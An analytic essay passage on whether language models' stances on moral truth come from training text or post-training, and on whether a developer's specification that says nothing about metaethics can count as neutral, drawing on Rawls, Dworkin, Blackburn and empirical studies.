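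None of the questions was about moral truth. Four of the five questions in the "values" category, where the answers moved most, were about making sacrifices for someone you love, and the other was about a relative marrying outside the family's religion. The question closest to metaethics, in a separate set on the supernatural, was whether karma, or cosmic justice, is real. The score for belief in karma rose from 1.32 to 1.84 on a scale from 0 to 3. But the score for belief in vampires rose more, from 0.84 to 1.53, so the altered models may just have become more likely to answer that things exist.

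This experiment also compared finished models. Cancelling one effect of safety training leaves the rest of post-training in place, so the altered model is not a base model. The experiment does show that training aimed at harmful requests can affect what a model says about God and the afterlife. Someone who stops believing in God can hardly go on thinking that morality comes from God, so the same training might also make models less likely to say that morality has a transcendent source, though Kim and colleagues didn't test this.

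The best evidence for the training text comes from models' internal activity rather than their answers to questions. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, using a psychological theory that divides moral concern into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In all seven base models, the internal activity already distinguished language about each foundation. Post-training altered these patterns in ways that differed between model families.

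The test for a pattern was lenient, requiring only a small minimum effect size and a score above 0.55, where guessing gives 0.5. Even so, the result makes it likely that models get their moral concepts from text. It does not show that they get a metaethical leaning from text, because an error theorist and a realist can both tell a remark about loyalty from a remark about fairness.

### What agreement between developers shows

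Models from different companies give similar answers about moral truth, which could come from the training text or from post-training. Developers train on much of the same public writing, while their specifications and raters differ, which suggests the text is the source. But their post-training also has a good deal in common. Lopez-Sola and colleagues saw agreement among six companies' models and, in light of the Llama comparison, thought post-training was a likely source.

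Models also give similar answers to questions unrelated to morality. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) collected one-word answers from 44 models and compared them with records of what people say when asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes similar uniformity in open-ended writing. If models converge on the same word even when the question isn't about morality, their shared preference for "constructivism" doesn't need an explanation specific to morality.

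The models' views on morality weren't especially uniform in the worldview survey. All eight models gave the same verdict in every run on 53 of the 119 positions, but a transcendent source of morality was among the positions that divided them most. Differences between the models must explain that division, and those differences could be in their training text, their post-training or both.

Another survey, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), compared models' judgments of 116 short moral stories with earlier judgments by a representative sample of Americans. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than the Americans did, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. But models from different developers also differed systematically from each other, and each developer's larger models were further from the American answers than its smaller ones.

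The effect of size could come from either the training text or later training. A larger model usually reproduces the patterns in its training text more accurately, but the writers of that text are not a representative sample of Americans, so the model's answers could easily be further from the public's. A larger model may also learn more from the same post-training. Researchers would need to compare the base versions of the large and small models to tell these explanations apart.

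### Simulated philosophers

In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) asked seven models to answer the PhilPapers questions as 277 real philosophers would. They gave the model a profile of each philosopher, including details such as areas of specialisation and where and when they earned their doctorate. They scored each answer from 0 (rejecting a view) to 1 (accepting it) and compared the spread of the simulated answers with the spread of the philosophers' own answers.

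In Shi and Haupt's draft, the average variance per question was 0.062 among the philosophers. Among the simulations it ranged from 0.026 for GPT-5.1 to 0.043 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the philosophers' variance was 1.4 to 2.4 times as high. Shi and Haupt made one of the seven models by further training a copy of another, so there were really six.

A model could represent the distribution of philosophers' views perfectly and still give answers that show more agreement than exists. Suppose a hundred ethicists have identical profiles and sixty of them are realists. A model that gives its most likely answer for each will produce "realist" a hundred times. Each answer is the best available guess, but together they leave out the forty anti-realists. Shi and Haupt set the temperature to zero, so the models always gave roughly their most likely answer, and some of the lost variance must come from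 that setting.

Stereotyping probably accounts for some of the rest. When GPT-5.1 simulated philosophers, specialists in the philosophy of biology were far more likely to accept a biological account of personal identity, with a correlation of 0.93. The strongest correlation of this kind in the full survey of philosophers was 0.29. The draft of *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* says such effects partly drive the loss of variety. The abstract posted under the same title in April 2026 makes only the safer claim that they are associated with it.

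Simulations of other populations have the same fault. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that current frontier models reproduce average opinion moderately well but still understate how much people's opinions vary. These studies don't directly measure what a model answers in its own voice. A model might understate the disagreement among 277 philosophers and still be evenly split when a user asks whether it thinks there are moral truths.

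One part of the experiment does bear on later training. To make the simulations more faithful, Shi and Haupt used direct preference optimisation to train Llama 3.1 8B on 3,434 answers from real philosophers, each paired with its opposite. The relationships between answers to different questions became more realistic, but the variance fell from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions the trained model gave the same answer for every philosopher. The training therefore narrowed the answers even though the philosophers in the training data disagreed with each other. Shi and Haupt used a β of 0.1, at which the preference formula turns small majorities into large ones. They also suggest that the cause may have been too little data or overfitting, and they didn't vary β to test whether it was responsible.

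### Models under different documents

If specifications shaped what models say about moral truth, models developed under different specifications should answer differently. OpenAI's Model Spec contains almost nothing on moral truth. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 discusses how Claude should handle moral uncertainty. DeepSeek and Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, appear to have published nothing comparable. The table lists some of the four companies' models and the document, if any, in force when each was released.

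| Model | Released | Developer's document at the time | Answers about moral truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | First draft of the Model Spec | Realism |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | An earlier constitution, from 2023 | Realism |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | None published | Realism |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Model Spec as rewritten in February 2025 | Realism in one exchange, subjectivity in another |
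| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | The earlier constitution | Anti-realism, then conceded |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Constitution of January 2026 | Constructivism in one debate, objective moral facts in two others |
| GLM 5 | February 2026 | None published | Subjectivity |

The first three rows are the only fair comparison, because the LessWrong test used the same question for all three models in the same month. The answer was realism for all three, so the differences between their documents had no visible effect on it. But none of the three had a document like Anthropic's new one. GPT-4o also came out within days of OpenAI's first draft, so that draft can't have guided much of the model's original training.

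The later rows are anecdotes. The exchange between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 comes from a comment in *llms views on philosophy 2026* (2026), a LessWrong discussion. The commenter pasted each model's replies to the other until Claude conceded. The other answers are single votes in Opper's debates. GPT-5 defended realism in the exchange with Claude and subjectivity in Opper's debates, so its specification can't explain the difference.

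It is unclear whether the new constitution changed Claude's answers. The timing seems to fit, since Opus 4.1 defended anti-realism before it and Opus 4.6 voted for objective moral facts after it. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet had chosen realism under the older document, so Claude's answers had already changed once without a new constitution. A document about moral uncertainty would also more naturally produce a hedged answer than a vote for moral facts as features of reality. And companies can train models on a document before publishing it, so its publication date is only a rough guide to which models it influenced.

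Even with better data, the documents would be hard to isolate because so much else differs between these models:

- the text they learned from, the languages in it and the date it ends;
- their size, and whether they reason at length before answering;
- the example replies, and whether another company's model wrote them;
- the raters or rating models, the training algorithm and the strength of its penalty;
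- any hidden instructions that the developer or the testing site added.

A match between developers' specifications and their models' answers can be misleading. Only DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B endorsed collectivism, one of the most divisive subjects in the worldview survey. Both come from Chinese developers, and no one has pointed to a comparable public specification from either. The amount of Chinese writing in the training text, Chinese raters or Chinese regulation would each be a more likely reason for the endorsements than the lack of a specification.

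Researchers could afford to run a controlled version by repeating Del Pinal and colleagues' experiment under three conditions: with a document that is silent on moral truth, with one that discusses moral uncertainty, and with ordinary helpful replies written without a document. They would keep everything else on the list the same, then ask each copy the metaethical questions.

### How far each route is supported

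Models almost certainly get their moral vocabulary and their familiarity with the five positions from the training text. It is unknown whether the text also makes them favor one position, because nobody has published a base model's answers to these questions. Some reward models kept the preferences of the base models they were trained from, which makes such an effect plausible and suggests that it could survive later training.

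The evidence for later training is stronger in one respect, because several experiments have used example replies and preference training to change a model's expressed attitudes, including attitudes that nobody was trying to change. The evidence for the training text comes mostly from what base models contain. I therefore expect later training to explain much of why finished models answer so consistently. I am less confident that it determines which view they favour, since it can strengthen a preference that came from the text.

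There is less evidence for rules about other subjects. The closest evidence is the spread of ethical outlooks under the four constitutions, which did not concern political balance or moral truth.

The metaethical answers show signs of only one route, which is what models learn to say about themselves. Several models in the Qualia Garden poll gave their training as the reason for choosing constructivism. Kim and colleagues add some indirect support. When they pushed their models toward claiming to be conscious, the survey answers moved about 2.6 times as far toward the public's as when they cancelled the effect of safety training. A model's account of itself thus seems to be connected to its answers on other subjects, although Kim and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that one causes the other. The explanations in the Qualia Garden poll may not be the real reasons for the models'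 choices, and they account for at most a minority of the constructivist answers.

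## Is a specification neutral if it says nothing about moral truth?

A developer whose specification says nothing about moral truth can truthfully say that it never asked for a model that leans toward one view, whichever stage of training produced the leaning. Whether that makes the specification neutral depends on whether neutrality should apply to its text, the model's answers, or the effect of those answers on readers.

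### Text, answers and effects

A specification's text is neutral if it asserts no position on moral truth. A model's answers are neutral if they favour no position, whether people ask about moral truth directly or only want advice. The model's effects are neutral if talking to it doesn't move people toward any one position.

Suppose a company publishes a long specification that never mentions moral truth. Its raters slightly prefer replies that call morality a human creation, because those replies happen to be better written, and training magnifies the preference. The finished model calls morality a human creation in 90 of every 100 replies. A university gives the model to its 1,000 first-year students. In September, 300 of them think morality is a human creation, and by June 400 do. At a similar university without the model, the number rises from 300 to 320. Although the specification is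 neutral, the model's answers favor one view and have probably moved about 80 students toward it.

Even neutral answers may change what students believe about moral truth. A second company might train its model to give all five positions equal space and never choose between them. Disagreement is a common reason for doubting that there are moral facts, so some students who were realists may take the length of the list as a sign that there is no right answer, and could become relativists.

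Effects are also the hardest of the three to check. Without the second university, we could not have known how many of the 100 students would have changed their minds anyway.

### The case for saying nothing

John Rawls dealt with a similar problem on a larger scale. Citizens of a democracy hold incompatible religious and philosophical views, yet they need principles of justice that all can accept. Rawls wanted those principles to be as independent as possible of controversial doctrines, including doctrines about what moral truth is. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Avoidance, method of*, explain that he mentioned this "method of avoidance" in only a few places, but that it matters for understanding his hopes for political liberalism and for not misreading his position on metaphysics.

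A developer can use almost the same argument. People who disagree about moral truth can all support a rule against helping torturers. If the developer added that torture is wrong because of moral facts that hold independently of all reasoning and feeling, it would lose the support of expressivists and probably Kantians, without changing which requests the model refuses. A software company also has no special knowledge of moral truth, and philosophers who have spent their careers on the subject still disagree. A company that picked a side might well pick the wrong one, and its model would then teach that view to everyone who asked.

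Quasi-realism suggests that a model can tell users cruelty is wrong without taking sides on moral truth, even though that sounds like stating a fact. According to Blackburn (1996), the "theoretical temperature" stays the same when someone moves from "slavery is bad" to "it is true that slavery is bad", or even to "it is really true and corresponds to the world". The longer sentences only repeat the condemnation with more emphasis, so an expressivist can sincerely use all of them. If Blackburn is right, a model that tells a woman her brother is mistaken about beating his dog condemns cruelty to dogs without endorsing realism, and its developer can let it talk this way without taking a position on moral truth.

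This reply depends on quasi-realism, which may not work. Quasi-realism rests on difficult claims in the philosophy of logic and language, and Blackburn himself called it premature to say whether his proposals stand up. The reply also covers only ordinary moral talk. A model that answers "is morality objective?" with "no, people invented it" has gone beyond ordinary talk, and a quasi-realist would object to that answer almost as strongly as a realist would. Blackburn takes "slavery is objectively wrong" to mean that slavery would be wrong whatever people thought about it, and he accepts that claim.

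Rawls's argument has a different difficulty, because someone has to practise avoidance. Rawls deliberately kept philosophical disputes out of his principles. A developer that writes nothing about moral truth keeps the disputes out of its specification, but gives the model no reason to keep them out of its replies. Users can ask a model follow-up questions, which they can't do with a country's constitution, so a developer who took Rawls seriously would want a rule such as "If you can help someone without taking a position on the status of morality, do so." Adding that rule would mean the specification was no longer silent about moral truth.

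Rawls also judged a state's neutrality by its aims. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, quote his suggestion that a neutral state does nothing "intended to favor or promote" one view of life and morality over another. The company in the example is neutral by that standard, since it never intended its students to change their minds. But Fisher and colleagues point out that outsiders can't fully discern a decision-maker's intentions. They couldn't tell an accidental leaning from a deliberate one that the developer kept out of the published text.

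### Is there anywhere neutral to stand?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought the idea of judging morality from a neutral position was a mistake. In *Objectivity and Truth* (1996), he attacks what he calls archimedean sceptics, after the Greek mathematician who wanted a place to stand outside the Earth so that he could move it. These sceptics agree that genocide and slavery are wrong. They deny only that the wrongness is "out there" in reality, and they claim that this denial takes no side in any moral argument and relies on no moral premises.

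Dworkin's main example is an argument about abortion in a case of serious fetal abnormality. One person says abortion is forbidden, another says it is mandatory, and a moderate says it is permissible but not mandatory. The moderate's view lies between the other two but isn't neutral, because it implies that both are wrong and that nobody should interfere with the decision on moral grounds. A sceptic then says all three are mistaken because moral judgments cannot be true or false. Dworkin thinks the sceptic is no more neutral than the moderate, because the sceptic's view also implies that it is a mistake either to demand or to oppose an abortion on moral grounds.

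Dworkin also imagines saying that abortion is wrong and then adding that he isn't merely venting his emotions, that his opinion is true, and that it describes what morality really demands. A sceptic would call these additions philosophy, but Dworkin regards them as further moral claims that clarify or emphasise the original one. On this view, "was slavery really wrong, or is that just our opinion?" is a moral question, and a model that replies "there's no fact of the matter" has given a moral answer. A developer who cares how the model answers "was slavery wrong?" should care just as much about how it answers the question of whether that is just our opinion.

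Defenders of silence can reply that the sceptic in Dworkin's argument about abortion asserts that the other three speakers are mistaken, while a silent specification asserts nothing. This is a good defence of the specification, but it doesn't extend to the model, which has to reply when a user asks. A model that replies "there's no right answer" takes the sceptic's position, but one that replies "I don't know" does not, because it doesn't claim to know that the other speakers are mistaken.

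Blackburn disputes Dworkin's claim that theories like Blackburn's require people to revise their moral opinions. Expressivists, as he puts it, "aren't in favor of genocide". Someone who thinks moral judgments express attitudes can still oppose or defend abortion as strongly as anyone else. The sceptic in Dworkin's example recommends leaving the decision alone only if she also believes people shouldn't act on a moral judgment unless it can be true, and an expressivist has no reason to believe that.

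Blackburn and Dworkin agree about more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Dworkin's central move is to treat questions about the objectivity of values as moral questions, and Blackburn complains that he himself has been making the same move since 1980. If they are right, a developer that already condemns torture would take on no further philosophical commitment by letting its model call torture objectively wrong. It would also have a moral reason to object if the model said that torture is wrong "but only by our standards".

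Many realists would not accept this, because they think there is a further question about what makes moral claims true, and that Blackburn and the realist answer it differently. Blackburn concedes that some people may give words such as "objective" more metaphysical weight than he does, and says that whether they do is an empirical question. That question matters more to a developer than the dispute about meaning. If users hear "objectively wrong" as an endorsement of realism, the model's answer may move them toward realism even if the quasi-realist is right about what the words commit speakers to.

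### Defaults without a reviewer

Apart from these arguments, a specification's silence makes a model's leaning on moral truth harder to notice and challenge. When OpenAI writes a clause about objectivity, users can object to it, commentators can compare it with the previous version, and testers can check whether the model follows it. None of this happens with a leaning the text never mentions, and the staff who trained the model might never find out about it.

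Fisher and colleagues argue that in politics even inaction favours the stronger side. They give the example of an international conflict, where neutrality often benefits the stronger nation. Similarly, a developer that leaves a model's answer about moral truth alone lets the model give whichever answer its training text, example replies and raters already favour, perhaps only slightly. The comparison is imperfect, because political inaction tends to help people who already have power, whereas training could as easily favour an unpopular view as a popular one.

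A defender of silence might answer that every specification omits thousands of philosophical questions. The five models in the LessWrong test also agreed about whether zombies are possible, and nobody asks OpenAI to add a clause about that. Each new clause takes effort to write and test, and it can conflict with existing ones. So critics of silence have to explain what is special about moral truth. One difference is that moral remarks appear constantly in models' replies about work, families and money, while zombies hardly ever come up. Another is that a person's view of moral truth might affect their behavior, which psychologists have tried to test.

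### Experiments on giving and cheating

*Moral realism as moral motivation* (Young and Durwin, 2012) reports a well-known experiment conducted near subway stations in Boston. Durwin was collecting for a charity that helps poor children, and 138 people stopped to talk to him. He asked 46 of them whether they agreed that some things are just morally right or wrong wherever you come from. He asked another 45 whether they agreed that culture and upbringing shape our morals, so that moral questions have no absolute right answers. He asked the remaining 47 neither question. People who heard the realist question were twice as likely to donate as those in either other group.

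Durwin knew which question he had asked, and part of his job was to persuade anyone who refused, so he could have unintentionally influenced the result. Young and Durwin report that canvassers who didn't know the hypothesis found the same basic pattern.

They also asked 200 people online how much of $20 they would give to a charity of their choice, without collecting any money, and analysed 191 of the answers. The average was $9.86 after the realist question, $7.32 after an anti-realist question about people finding their own moral truths, and $6.17 after an unrelated question. The difference between the last two figures could easily be chance (p = 0.32). In both experiments, the realist question seems to have raised giving, and the anti-realist question had no clear effect. Online, more people in the realist group offered the full $20, but fewer offered anything at all (80%, compared with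 90% in each of the other groups), though this difference could also be chance.

The review *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism* summarises 2013 research by the psychologists Rai and Holyoak. People they prompted to think of morality as objective were less likely to cheat in a lottery, and less likely to say they would be willing to steal, than people prompted to think of it as subjective. The review also lists experiments in which such prompts strengthened belief in God.

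This is weak evidence that a model's metaethics could change how its users behave. The realist question on the street was whether some things are wrong everywhere, and a Kantian constructivist could have said yes to that. Only one person disagreed with whichever question Durwin asked them, which suggests that the questions brought a familiar idea to mind for a few minutes and did not change anyone's settled view. Young and Durwin expect that the effect would probably disappear if people considered both views at once. If so, a model that describes the whole debate might not affect giving, even if a model that defends one position does.

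Nobody else appears to have published a direct replication of either paper. FLoRA Replication Atlas' *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, part of a database of attempts to repeat published findings, has 58 entries for the journal that published Young and Durwin's paper, and neither paper is among them. The list is incomplete, but it is not encouraging about work from that period. It includes eight studies from 2012 and 2013 with a recorded attempt at replication, and seven of those attempts failed. (Researchers may prefer to repeat results they already doubt, so the failure rate for the whole journal could be lower.)

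A closely related finding has also failed to replicate. Young and Durwin cite an experiment by Mazar, Amir and Ariely in which people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a puzzle task than people who had recalled books from high school. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* combines 25 attempts to repeat the experiment, with 5,786 participants, and finds no such effect. The experiment reminded people of moral rules without asking whether those rules were true, so the failed replication doesn't refute Young and Durwin, but it makes it harder to believe that a single question could have a large effect.

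If the effects are real, some may be unwelcome. In *Should morality be abolished?*, Wright and Pölzler (2021) report two studies that support the idea that making moral judgments leaves people less tolerant of those who disagree, but only when they are realists about the issue. A model that made its users more realist might therefore make them more generous to charities but less tolerant of disagreement. Other people seem to notice the difference, since Moss et al. found that people see relativists as more tolerant and empathic, and as having better character. Pölzler expects relativism to have negligible effects in most everyday situations. In Scientific American's *Is Moral Relativism Really a Problem?*, he points out that sympathy, natural inhibition and the fear of prison also stop people from committing murder, whatever they think about moral truth.

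The chatbot experiments that Fisher and colleagues cite are about politics. In several, talking to a politically biased model changed people's opinions or decisions, and in one the influence persisted even when people knew about the bias. A chatbot could plausibly also shift someone's view of moral truth, especially if most people have no settled view. But a change in political opinion is not evidence about giving or cheating. A direct test would randomly assign people to discuss a moral problem with a model that speaks as a realist, a relativist or a neutral guide to the debate, then offer them a chance to donate real money and ask about their views again a month later.

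### Borrowing from political neutrality

Fisher and colleagues conclude that a politically neutral model is impossible, partly because the political spectrum has no neutral point, since moderates hold a position too, and partly because neutrality itself expresses values such as tolerance. But they think developers can approximate neutrality, and they propose eight techniques for doing so. Four apply to single replies, three to a whole system, and one to all the systems people use. Most of them have some counterpart for moral truth.

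| Technique | Applied to moral truth | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Decline to discuss whether there are moral truths | Only to direct questions |
| Avoidance | Explain what metaethics is without answering | Only to direct questions |
| Reasonable pluralism | Describe all the main positions | Well, for direct questions |
| Output transparency | Label a reply as realist or relativist | Poorly in everyday advice |
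| Uniform neutrality | Give realists and relativists the same answer | Well |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirror the user's own view | Yes, but dishonestly |
| System transparency | Publish the model's measured leaning | Well |
| Neutrality through diversity | Offer models with different leanings | Not while models agree |

Pluralism is in some ways easier in metaethics than in politics. Five metaethical positions fit in a paragraph, while a political question can have dozens of reasonable answers, and lists of them get long and tiring, as Fisher and colleagues admit. The developer still has to decide which metaethical positions are reasonable. For example, about 5% of philosophers accept or lean toward error theory, and a developer could defensibly include it or leave it out.

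None of the techniques for single replies works well on passing remarks. A woman who asks whether her brother is right to beat his dog doesn't want a survey of five positions. It would be absurd to add a label saying that "he's mistaken" may assume moral realism, and in Blackburn's view the label would also be false.

Uniform neutrality, which means treating users alike whatever their background, is more promising because researchers can check it by comparing a model's answers to realist and relativist users, without deciding which position is correct. Reflective neutrality is the opposite policy, under which the model agrees with each user. Models that side with most users already come close to it by accident. Its advocates could say that this avoids favouring anyone, but if there are moral truths, a model that confirms their existence to one user and denies it to the next tells one of them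 something false. On a political question, agreeing with users might at least help them work out what they want.

Diversity would require models that give conflicting answers about moral truth. If no model's answers favor expressivism or error theory, a user who consults several models will not see either position defended. A developer could deliberately train a model to defend error theory, though it would probably be hard to market.

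To make systems more transparent, Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would break a model's biases down by type and list their likely sources. They recommend separate labels for different countries and languages. A metaethical version could show how often the model chose each position, how much the wording affected its choice, and how often it stated moral claims plainly in advice. Fisher and colleagues leave open who should decide what goes on the label. For a metaethical label, those people would have to decide, for example, whether to count constructivists as realists.

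### What could a developer do instead?

A developer could state a position without using the vocabulary of metaethics. "Some things, such as torturing someone for fun, are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them" would satisfy realists, Kantian constructivists and quasi-realists. Reviewers could object to the clause and testers could check it. But the developer would be rejecting relativism and error theory on behalf of everyone who uses the model. Relativism has substantial support outside philosophy departments. According to Scientific American, about 64% of all responses in Pölzler and Wright's survey favoured some form of it. The developer could also be wrong, and the training could change the model's views on more topics than intended. A small model learned deontology from replies about harassment, and a model trained to be firm about torture might become firm about euthanasia too.

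Stating uncertainty sounds more modest, and it would suit a developer who is unsure. But if Dworkin is right, doubting whether anything is objectively wrong is the same as doubting whether slavery is wrong, and few developers would publish that doubt. Even if the two doubts are separate in theory, a model may not keep them separate. Fisher and colleagues turned the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions that they thought deserved plain answers. GPT-4o answered 31 plainly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet described several viewpoints in reply to 33 and avoided another eight. GPT-4o also classified the replies, and two people who checked a sample agreed 75% of the time. Fisher and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's emphasis on caution explains Claude's replies, though they didn't test this. A developer that writes uncertainty into its specification would need to test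 whether the model has begun to hedge about whether slavery is wrong.

The developer could also take no position in the specification and publish measurements of the model's answers. Asking one question in ten wordings, with six orders of the options and 20 runs of each, takes only 1,200 short answers per model. This approach respects Rawls's reasons for avoiding the dispute and gives outsiders something to review. But it leaves the leaning in place, and the political experiments suggest that telling people about a bias doesn't stop it from influencing them. Few users would read the figures. A developer could also choose the wordings that make its model look most balanced, so outsiders would need the raw answers or access to run their own tests. Once the developer has seen that its model picks constructivism nine times in ten, it should be ready to defend a decision to leave the model alone.

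A developer could combine these options by adding one sentence that tells the model to describe the main positions fairly when someone asks about moral truth, letting it make ordinary moral remarks without disclaimers, and publishing the measurements with each release. That would leave the model's passing assumptions mostly as they are, which is tolerable if Blackburn is right about ordinary moral talk and less so if he is wrong. Developers who prefer to state a position or their uncertainty would also need the measurements, because a model trained on a realist clause might repeat it when asked about moral truth and still tell a user, a few messages later, that right and wrong depend on her upbringing.
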